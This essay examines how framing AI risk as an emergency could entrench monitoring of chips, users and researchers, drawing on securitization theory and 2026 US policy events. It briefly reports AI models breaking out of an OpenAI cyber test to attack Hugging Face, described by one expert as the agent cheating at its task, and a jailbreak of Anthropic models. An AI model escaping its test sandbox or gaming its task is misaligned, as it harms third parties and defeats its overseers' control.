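# How framing AI risk as an emergency could entrench intrusive monitoring

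## What is the worry, and what would be monitored?

Some scientists, company heads and politicians believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that governments should respond as they would to a war or an attack. Others, including some who believe in the danger, worry that a government in an emergency might watch computers, AI users and AI researchers far more closely than voters would allow in normal times, and might never stop. Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* is about this process.

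### The danger, and why some call it an emergency

People who warn of an AI catastrophe mostly worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means someone using an AI system to attack vital computer networks or to make a biological or chemical weapon. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, but judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control.

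That was in February. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered this the first real instance of what researchers had long feared, though the immediate damage was limited. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what its testers asked. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest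 danger rating, in one of its models.

People who call AI an emergency point to the stakes and to how little time there may be to respond. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who chaired the safety report, told a writer for the magazine New Humanist that humanity had decades to respond to climate change but may not have decades to respond to AI. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. In remarks that appear in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he argued that leading experts warn AI could wipe out humanity, and that Congress lets companies build it without the most basic safeguards.

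The speech was an argument and had no legal effect. As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can make a formal declaration under the National Emergencies Act. Such a declaration can activate legal powers. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI has sat in a Senate committee since September.

### Compute, users and researchers

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models, usually counted in chips or in the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and check what the owners do with them. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Training runs below a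 set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, would need no approval or monitoring. Its drafters think the plan is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and the most capable models need thousands of them.

Monitoring users means recording who they are, what they ask a model, or both. A know-your-customer rule, of the kind banks follow, requires the provider to verify and record who its customers are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a system that would monitor conversations to look for people or AI systems doing forbidden AI research. It would run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on everything passing through a model in use, including the user's prompts, the model's answers and any tools it calls. Many AI companies already screen their own services for prohibited uses. Under this system, they would also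 have to prove to outside inspectors that the screening misses nothing. Scher thinks inspectors could be confident of that only if the screening covered virtually all the relevant chips.

Researchers become a target for monitoring because chips are only one source of AI progress. If governments cap compute alone, better algorithms and data will keep improving capabilities. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, therefore lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Under one of them, researchers in high-risk fields would submit their results to an authority, which would approve or block publication. The US Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons design information secret by default, is a precedent. The number of people affected would depend on who is included. Scher gives a range from thousands,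 if only the technical staff of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) are included, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company is. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable.

### One word for very different intrusions

The word "monitoring" covers measures that vary widely in how intrusive they are. One of the mildest on Scher's list is a signed statement in which five or more employees from different parts of a company periodically attest that it is doing no forbidden research. A duty to keep records of code, meetings and computing jobs, and to hand them over on request, is somewhat more demanding. Full-time auditors inside the company would go further, on the model of the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Under stricter measures, inspectors would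 oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their own phones. The list also includes lie detectors, sting operations and the interception of communications.

Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines an even worse scenario, in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-powered fake personas. They build trust over months, then enter the private Signal and Telegram groups where people organize protests. Nobody in the AI safety debate proposes this as a safeguard against AI. But people use "monitoring" to describe both a state reading private messages and a company filing a form, and a sound argument against one may fail against the other.

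Monitoring proposals differ in what they collect, who sees the result, and how many people they cover. A chip's power draw reveals much less about a person than the text of a conversation. A classifier that passes on only suspicious cases is less intrusive than an official who reads everything, so Scher favors automated methods, with human review only when needed. Officials then read fewer conversations, but the system still scans the same number.

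### How a temporary power outlives its purpose

Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down a country's hospitals, and the legislature passes a law letting the president, after declaring an emergency, order AI companies to hand over users' conversations with their models. This is an emergency power, a legal authority that a government may use only after declaring or finding exceptional circumstances. Such powers have a poor reputation even among people who see good uses for them. *Unlawful Actions for Good*, by Schmidt and Kimbrell, quotes and criticizes the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, who defend some uses but concede that executives have often invoked emergencies to get around the normal democratic or legal process.

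The legislature might add a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date, say after three years, unless legislators renew it. Chachko and Linos, answering their critics in the legal blog Notice & Comment, say their proposal would operate only where clear sunset provisions exist and courts actively review emergency measures. The European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but, according to the essay in New Humanist, sets no hard expiry date. A sunset clause may also come with a grandfathering clause, which lets orders or investigations already under way continue after the law expires, so an order issued in the last week of the third year could run into the fourth.

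Entrenchment means that a measure persists after the reason given for it has weakened or gone, as when legislators keep renewing the law long after the hospitals have fixed the weakness and people have stopped expecting a repeat. Function creep is a separate failure and can begin in the first month. It means using a monitoring system, or the data it gathers, for purposes other than the one that justified it, as when the police search those stored conversations for tax fraud. Software makes this easy. Scher expects it to be only slightly difficult to add AI research to the list of things that companies' classifiers already look for, and adding another forbidden subject would presumably be no harder. Much of the fear of entrenchment and function creep comes from the surveillance powers that the US Congress passed, with expiry dates, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

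### The argument in four steps

The worry is easier to test when each step stands on its own:

1. The claim that AI is an emergency wins acceptance.
2. Acceptance allows governments to set up monitoring that ordinary politics would refuse.
3. The monitoring lasts after the reason for it has gone.
4. Its harm then outweighs its benefit.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A reader who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance. That is too low to predict a permanent system of surveillance, but high for an outcome that serious.

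Polls, votes and formal declarations can all help show whether the emergency framing has been accepted, but they can conflict. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People can believe in a risk without accepting emergency measures against it, however, and public opinion is not the only opinion that matters. Several employees of leading AI companies backed the Sanders bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. A California bill to regulate large AI firms failed in 2024, although New Humanist reports that four in five Americans supported it.

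Strong evidence that accepting AI risk as an emergency leads to more monitoring would be a measure that legislators rejected in normal times and passed once they saw an emergency. Official language that links the two ideas is weaker evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) begins with an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping called on China to set up "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) argues that concern about catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for American officials to invoke emergency powers before any actual emergency occurs. Monitoring that arose without the emergency framing would be evidence against the link, and one example is the classifiers that AI companies already run on their users' conversations.

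The claim that monitoring outlasts its reason is about frequency, and people often make it with great confidence. "Measures that were introduced as temporary rarely disappear once the emergency fades," writes Mamulashvili, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard. Testing this requires counting how many of the powers that governments passed as temporary ended on time and how many were renewed, and checking whether the original reason still held at each renewal. A list of well-known powers that persisted is not enough, because people write less about powers that quietly lapsed. Mamulashvili also raises a problem of definition by asking what happens when no clear moment feels like "after." If the danger from AI is real and does not fade, monitoring that continues for thirty years has not outlived its reason, and it would be a mistake to call it entrenched.

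Weighing harm against benefit is the hardest part. The harm would include documented abuse of the data, as well as research people dropped and things they stopped saying because they thought someone was watching. The benefit would be the catastrophes that monitoring prevented, which leave little trace. The answer also depends on the period counted. After the reason for a system has gone, its benefit is small almost by definition, so even modest harm outweighs it. Over the system's whole life, the benefit could be greater than the harm. In a 2023 survey cited in New Humanist, the median AI expert put the chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), if anyone achieves it, would kill or permanently disempower humanity within a century at 5 percent. Anyone who takes that figure seriously could think that reducing the risk justifies decades of needless inspection afterwards.

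### Accepting the risk and fearing the response

None of these steps requires AI to be harmless. Some opponents of monitoring think the danger is imaginary, so they consider monitoring useless from the start, whether or not it ends on time. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below that of an asteroid strike. The worry about entrenchment is most relevant to people who put the chance higher, because they have a reason to want monitoring.

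The loudest warnings usually come from critics of the response to AI risk, but some people who favour controls share the worry. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns of "permanent emergency governance" over computation, research and information. Peter Thiel, an investor in several AI companies, attacked a 2024 report on governing compute as a blueprint for totalitarianism that might end in the monitoring of every keystroke. A New Humanist writer considers this hyperbolic, but says the report's own contributors saw a danger to civil liberties in such a scheme and thought it could strengthen those already in power and "entrench authoritarian regimes." Scher takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence could cause human extinction and wants governments to be able to enforce a halt. Scher still lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate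 research and "surveillance overreach" among the ways bad actors could misuse the methods on the list.

People who fear both AI and the emergency response to it face a timing problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. People with both fears have a further reason not to wait, because a legislature that writes its monitoring rules before a disaster has time to argue about their limits.

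## How does calling something a threat to survival change what governments may do?

The most influential answer comes from Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, international relations scholars who worked together at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Other scholars call their circle the Copenhagen School. Wæver asked what a politician does by calling something a security threat, whereas earlier debates were mostly about which dangers deserved that label.

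### From speaker to audience

Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling something a security problem is a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action, as it does when someone makes a promise or a bet. An official who calls something a security problem claims a "special right" to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

Calling something a security problem is powerful because states have long used the term for threats that could end the state as a self-governing unit. If that happened, no other question would matter, so a security problem takes priority over the budget and ordinary civil liberties. Wæver compares this to war. Entering a war is a political decision, but a state that is in one has to fight by the logic of war or lose, and he thinks the same holds when the war is only a metaphor.

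Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde made this into a general method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the old link between security and survival but looked for it in five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Their central condition, quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, is that the speaker, or "securitizing actor," must present an issue as a threat to the survival of a "referent object" and so win support for emergency measures that the rules would otherwise forbid. The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger, such as a state or humanity.

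Wæver developed the idea by studying communist Eastern Europe, and Poland in 1981 illustrates each part of it. The speaker was General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the Communist Party and the government. On December 13 he told television viewers that the country stood at the edge of an abyss. In his account, the referent object was the Polish nation and state. Wæver would probably say it was the communist system and the people who ran it, since "order" in Eastern Europe meant their survival. The claimed threat was Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members, and its strikes. The exceptional measure was martial law, under which the authorities interned thousands of activists and cut the telephone lines. When the lines came back, callers heard a recording that repeated "monitored conversation."

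The audience is harder to identify. Most Poles had no say. Jaruzelski needed the officers, police and party officials who would carry out martial law to accept his claim, and enough of them did. By 1989 that kind of support had disappeared across the region. Wæver describes the collapse of the regimes as the failure of a speech act. He argues that years of economic failure had worn away the ruling elites' belief in their own account, and that when the final crisis came nobody wanted to be the one to call for order.

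Presenting an issue as a threat to survival is called a securitizing move. As Léonard and Kaunert summarize it, the issue becomes a security issue only once the audience accepts the move. According to the 1998 book, acceptance is more likely if the speaker has authority, the story includes a point of no return and a possible way out, and people already associate the thing in question with danger, as they do tanks.

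Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition from Buzan and Wæver, in which securitization succeeds when a political community comes to share an understanding of the threat. That understanding must make it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures, but the government does not have to adopt any. A country could therefore securitize AI, in the Copenhagen sense, without passing any monitoring laws. Success is also not evidence that the threat is real, because the theory has no test for that. A warning about an asteroid on course for Earth would go through the same steps as one about an invented conspiracy.

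### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver thinks it is a mistake to treat security as good and insecurity as its opposite. In his terms, both involve a security problem, and security only adds a response to it. People who do not have the problem do not talk about security at all. Under the slogan "less security, more politics!", he therefore prefers moving an issue back into normal politics, which he calls desecuritization, to adding more protection.

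Wæver's main reason is that rulers decide when the label applies. He writes that challenging them is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western politicians who favoured détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet bloc, tried to make Eastern governments feel safer so that they would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver believes this policy softened the regimes enough to help make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he does not think it produced them.

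He was also wary of calling environmental damage a security problem, though he understood the appeal. Buzan had pointed out that the label signals danger and can mobilize a society quickly. But polluters mostly do not intend the harm they cause, so there is no enemy to defeat. The label also encourages people to look for enemies abroad and overlook their own part in the damage. It favours a centralized state response, which suits an invasion better than a problem with millions of separate causes. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers pay for environmental costs rather than "arming the state with emergency powers derived from an analogy with war."

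Some of these points apply to AI better than others. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen does intend harm, so the point about intent has little force in that case. The point about centralized control is stronger, because it depends on how widely the relevant chips, software and skills have spread.

Wæver's preference for normal politics is a political judgment that the theory does not prove. A contributor to Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* notes that the theory came with "pre-installed politics" because it began with people contesting security in Eastern Europe in the 1980s. Taking an issue away from a communist politburo was plainly a gain for freedom, but leaving an urgent danger with a legislature that has ignored it for years is less clearly a gain. Rita Floyd, a later securitization scholar, has proposed criteria for when securitization is justified.

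### Security as office routine

Wæver's account depends on somebody making a claim. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, the best-known members of the Paris School, think that much of the growth in security happens without one. According to Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, Bigo objected to limiting securitization to urgency, survival and exceptional practices, and looked for it in bureaucratic routines.

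The main actors in this account are the police, border officials, intelligence analysts and companies whose job is to manage danger. They decide what counts as a warning sign, build the databases that record it, and compete for budgets. In Bigo's account, professionals who gain credibility by fighting terrorists and counterfeiters use it to justify watching political activists and people who cross borders. Bigo argues in a later article that policies of suspicion produce "lists of persons of interest," and that the categories of suspect keep growing until they include everyone. Bigo and Delmas-Marty (2011) add in *The State and Surveillance* that security professionals use predictive software to reduce many possible futures to one, often the worst.

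In a book on asylum and migration in the European Union, Huysmans argues that security policies grow gradually out of earlier ones. In a later article, *Democratic curiosity in times of surveillance*, Huysmans (2016) asks what this means for democratic control. Courts and parliaments work best when they can identify the institution that makes the decisions. But surveillance now also runs through private contractors, electronic tags on offenders outside prison, and ordinary devices, often with no clear centre.

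Huysmans contrasts this with the response to Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor who leaked documents on American mass surveillance in 2013. Newspapers published the documents over many months, and parliaments demanded explanations. These familiar methods worked partly because Snowden had exposed state programmes that people could name. Huysmans still thinks central authorities matter, but he worries that democratic institutions may not be able to reach the rest of the system.

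### Two routes to lasting monitoring

On the Copenhagen account, lasting monitoring would probably begin with an event that has a clear date. For example, after an attack, a president declares that the country's survival is at stake, and the legislature passes a law requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers. The law then lasts only if people make new claims of danger or habitually treat the subject as urgent. According to the 1998 book, such a habit can form when a threat persists or recurs, because the response can become institutionalized and nobody has to argue for it any more. The book's example is the Netherlands, where the word "dikes" is enough to convey priority.

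Under the Paris account, we would expect monitoring to start more quietly. An AI company already screens conversations for prohibited uses. A police unit asks for a simple way to receive the worst cases, a contractor builds it, and the unit hires analysts to read them. A few years later, the analysts ask for two more categories of conversation. Nobody has declared an emergency, and no single decision seems important enough for parliament to debate.

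Each route would leave different evidence. If the Copenhagen account is right, monitoring should jump after successful claims of emergency, and supporters should appeal to survival when the law comes up for renewal. Steady growth in budgets, staff and data-sharing agreements, before and after any crisis, would fit the Paris account better, as would function creep without a new law.

A sunset clause is a much better remedy for the Copenhagen route than for the Paris one. It forces supporters of an emergency law to argue for it again, and they may fail. But when the monitoring rests on contracts, technical standards and ordinary police powers, there may be no emergency law to expire. A single system can also take both routes, as when a database is funded because of an emergency and then stays in use as a matter of routine. The law might then end on time and leave most of the monitoring in place.

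### When the thing in danger is humanity

Most of the theory's cases involve states or nations, which easily come to see each other as threats. Someone who speaks for a single person, or for the whole world, has more trouble finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) came to think the school had paid too little attention to levels above the state. They use "macrosecuritization" for securitization at the global level, with humanity or another very large group as the referent object.

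During the Cold War, for example, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and people understood many local conflicts in terms of that larger one. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, find a similar effect in climate politics, where the idea of a planetary threat shapes how people see the ice sheet as a danger, both in Greenland and on distant coasts.

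A claim that AI could destroy humanity is a macrosecuritizing move, but humanity has no parliament to accept it, so national governments have to. They would probably act on it through their own laws and agencies. This could make monitoring last longer, because no single government can declare a global danger over, and each can point to laboratories in another country as a reason to continue. The claim is also less likely to be accepted in the first place, because many audiences with different interests have to agree.

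### Risk management has no obvious last day

Governments can also act on a danger without calling it an emergency. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) treats this as a separate kind of speech act with its own logic. Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as an army about to invade. Risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible, such as houses on a flood plain. It leads to long-term precaution, whereas securitization leads to emergency defence.

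Police who arrested a group that was using an AI model to plan an attack would be responding to a threat, while a permanent register of large chip clusters would be closer to riskification. Other writers had argued that risk politics is effectively a new form of security politics, because it makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to merely possible dangers. Corry thinks this conflates the two, and that risk politics has its own advantages and dangers.

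Riskification may still threaten civil liberties, even though it does not ask anyone to suspend the normal rules. In their study of the "war on terror," Aradau and van Munster describe a precautionary approach in which governments try to avoid catastrophe "at all costs." An ordinary risk manager compares the burden of each safeguard with the harm it is likely to prevent, and stops adding safeguards when the burden is greater. If the harm has no upper limit and nobody can estimate its probability, this comparison provides no stopping point. Aradau and van Munster find that governments respond with an "insatiable quest for knowledge," which includes profiling, surveillance and intelligence gathering.

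Officials can take even a year without attacks as a sign that the monitoring works or that the next attack is still being prepared. E-International Relations, drawing on the same study, describes how uncertainty becomes the reason to act, so a lack of specific evidence does not stop officials. Opponents can ask whether an emergency is over, but they cannot easily ask that about a permanent risk, and a monitoring system could become entrenched without anyone having claimed an exceptional power.

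Aradau and van Munster analyse how governments reasoned after 9/11, but they do not count how many precautionary measures ended, so their study cannot show that such measures usually last. Their study also contains contrary evidence. An American official told Congress that insurers had judged terrorism uninsurable "at this time," yet private companies remained major insurers against it. When people can quantify a catastrophe, they can argue about how much precaution is enough. Precaution has no natural end, but a legislature can set one by stating in advance what level of risk it will accept.

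### How well does the theory hold up?

The most common complaint is that the theory is vague about the audience. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that the Copenhagen School makes the success of a threat claim depend on the audience but pays too little attention to who the audience is and how speakers persuade it. In his view, success also depends on the circumstances and on the relative power of speaker and listeners. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes a later warning from Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka that researchers will struggle to choose between rival explanations while the criteria for the audience remain unspecified.

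Balzacq distinguishes moral support, which may come from the public, from the formal support of a body such as a parliament. Paul Roe examined the role of different audiences in Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. He argued that Tony Blair's government won broad agreement that Saddam Hussein was a threat, but much less agreement that invasion was the right response. Huge crowds marched against the war in London that February, but the House of Commons voted for it in March and the invasion went ahead. The case supports the idea that acceptance matters, but only if we distinguish accepting the threat from accepting the measure, and one audience from another, which the original theory did not do clearly.

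Vuori defends the speech act approach by distinguishing between persuading an audience and changing people's rights and duties. Bernie Sanders's speech on AI may have persuaded its audience without changing anyone's rights or duties. A president's formal declaration of an emergency could change them even if hardly anyone believed the reasons for it.

"Exceptional" is just as hard to define, because it depends on what was normal before. This is a serious problem for studying entrenchment. When a legislature first allows the police to search a database without a warrant, the power may be plainly exceptional. After twenty years of renewals it is normal, and a researcher who compares it only with the year before will find nothing unusual, so the comparison has to be with the rules before the crisis.

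Climate change is a hard test of the theory. People often discuss it in the language of crisis and even apocalypse, as Methmann and Rothe (2012) note in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*. If such language reliably led to exceptional measures, they should be common by now, but Methmann and Rothe find mostly piecemeal, technocratic policies of the kind associated with risk management. They attribute this to the way apocalyptic talk combines the logic of security with the logic of risk.

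That may be right, but it shows how easily scholars can adjust the theory to fit a result. If emergency measures had followed, they would have counted as securitization. Since none did, one scholar can say that the move failed and another that it succeeded in a different form. Scholars also tend to choose their cases after the outcome is known, and a speech that led to a new law attracts more attention than a forgotten one. Wæver admits that an analyst can often tell only "with hindsight" how much legitimacy a speaker had. He had written in early 1989 that the most interesting thing about a speech act is that it might fail, yet the collapse later that year still surprised him.

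Critics on Duck of Minerva conclude that securitization theory describes a process but falls well short of a full causal explanation and neglects how opponents argue back. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, finds the theory too narrow because it focuses on what dominant actors say, the moment they intervene, and threats alone. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* adds that scholars have no agreed method for applying it. Wæver has replied that the variety of methods is a strength.

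Variety is useful for generating explanations but not for predicting how AI monitoring will develop. The theory gives no success rate for securitizing moves, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely the first two steps of the argument about AI are. Researchers can still use it to design a fair test if they name the audience and the normal rules before looking at the result. The audience would be Congress and the president for an American monitoring law, and might be a few managers and their lawyers for a company that voluntarily passes users' conversations to the police.

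## Is AI risk already being treated as an emergency?

What the Biden and second Trump administrations said about AI was a poor guide to the powers they used. The Biden administration mostly described AI as a risk to manage, but it regulated AI under a Cold War defence law and an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign hackers. The second Trump administration promised not to interfere with the industry, then made one company withdraw its two most advanced models.

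### How officials talk about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages using a set of 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "regulation," and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

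They found two main patterns in the government texts. Some texts name an enemy, stress urgency and favour military or exceptional responses. Others describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend regulation and monitoring, which is close to what Corry calls riskification. "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times and alongside "threat" only 7 times. That fits the concern that monitoring can grow without anyone claiming there is an emergency.

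The clearest contrast is between the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2019 interim report and Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent, respectively. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference reflects what each institution is for. That is plausible, but two texts cannot establish it. They come from different years and presidencies, and an order that sets rules will naturally mention regulation more than a national security commission does. Since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, the researchers also asked whether the president in office mattered, but they called the evidence inconclusive.

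The sample is small and entirely American, and it ends in 2024, before the events that have most changed the debate. Code counts measure how often people raise a subject, not what they want to do about it. The biggest limit is that the study covers speakers but not audiences, so it can identify securitizing moves but not which of them succeeded.

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this normal politics, comparable to what governments ask of drug makers and airlines. But they think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

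### Fear of AI and fear of rivals

Scientists and technical groups more often speak on behalf of humanity. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the study classes this statement as threat-based macrosecuritization. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists also warn of existential risk but mostly ask for regulation and research.

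Such appeals have a poor record with governments. In a 2023 doctoral thesis summarized by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Nathan Sears argued that earlier attempts to securitize threats to humanity failed mainly because great powers put their own power and security first. Major powers have more room to agree when they put the threat to humanity first.

Rivalry can still make the world safer by accident, as when the United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. But a government that sees AI mainly as a contest may decide to build it faster. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would probably subject its researchers to secrecy and vetting, but it would be a strange response to the fear that AI itself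 could escape control.

China shows a similar split. Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government had presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, academics and the public behind its development. More recently, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities have been extending the country's emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover), but the authorities have yet to work out concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning. Monitoring would be part of the warning phase. Despite its name, the framework is a form of standing preparation, closer to riskification than to emergency rule.

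### Does worry amount to consent?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites this figure in a comparison of five surveys. An October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

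These numbers are strong evidence that many people take the claim of danger seriously but, as with the invasion of Iraq, much weaker evidence that they accept a particular response. The 73 percent includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned about something that "could" happen. A person who distrusts AI companies might want them inspected but object to them passing users' conversations to the police. Fear of AI may even reduce support for surveillance, since AI would do much of the watching.

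A poll could measure consent by naming a policy, what people would give up under it, and how long it would last. For example, it could ask whether the government should be able to see what people ask a chatbot, for as long as officials think AI is dangerous. I would expect support well below 73 percent.

 

Some critics reject the emergency framing altogether. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This shows that a leader can repeat the warning and still push for less regulation,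 though it doesn't prove the companies' motives. On the American left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why anyone should panic when existing laws would do.

Public worry had not produced strict federal rules by the summer of 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, then issued a mild order on June 2 that put it at odds with most of the country. Ten days later, the administration used a much stronger power without asking the public or Congress.

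### Borrowed powers

Although the reporting duty in Biden's order looked like normal politics, its legal basis was less ordinary. The preamble to the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States." The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, traces the authority for the testing and reporting duties in section 4.2 to the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, early in the Korean War, to help the president prepare industry for national defence.

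A president can use the Act to collect information from companies without declaring an emergency, so this was not an emergency power in the strict sense. But it let Biden impose a new duty on software companies without a new law. The duty ended when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It ended because voters had elected a president who opposed it, not because of a sunset clause or evidence that the danger had passed.

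Another part of section 4.2 did rest on an emergency. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden said he was adding record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreign customers of American cloud services who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. He relied on the "continuing national emergency" over malicious cyber activity, which Obama had declared in April 2015. Trump had already used the same emergency in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule to carry out both presidents' instructions.

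Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The cyber emergency Obama declared was still in force in June 2025, when Trump amended Obama's original order, citing the same emergency laws (Federal Register, 2025). Foreign hacking had not stopped, so it would be wrong to call the declaration entrenched. But Obama created it to punish hackers, and his successors used it to find out who was renting computers. This resembles function creep, although an AI model that can write attack code has an obvious connection to hacking.

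Congress let the Export Administration Act, which governed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, expire in August 2001. A few weeks before the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents renewed that declaration every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

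The old law expired on schedule, but an emergency declaration kept its powers in force for 17 years. Congress then made them permanent. The need to control sensitive exports had probably never gone away, so this too falls short of entrenchment. But the change meant that by 2026 the Commerce Department could use these powers without an emergency.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter had not explained the danger in any detail. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around the model's safeguards, and it had seen a demonstration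 that exposed only a few minor, known software flaws.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports of a more serious problem, in which the jailbreak gave access to the models' unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" who wanted to use Mythos. It then lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

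Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers check its legal basis. The letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence in certain countries. Neither provision requires anyone to declare an emergency. Such private letters are fairly common for chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but none had been this broad.

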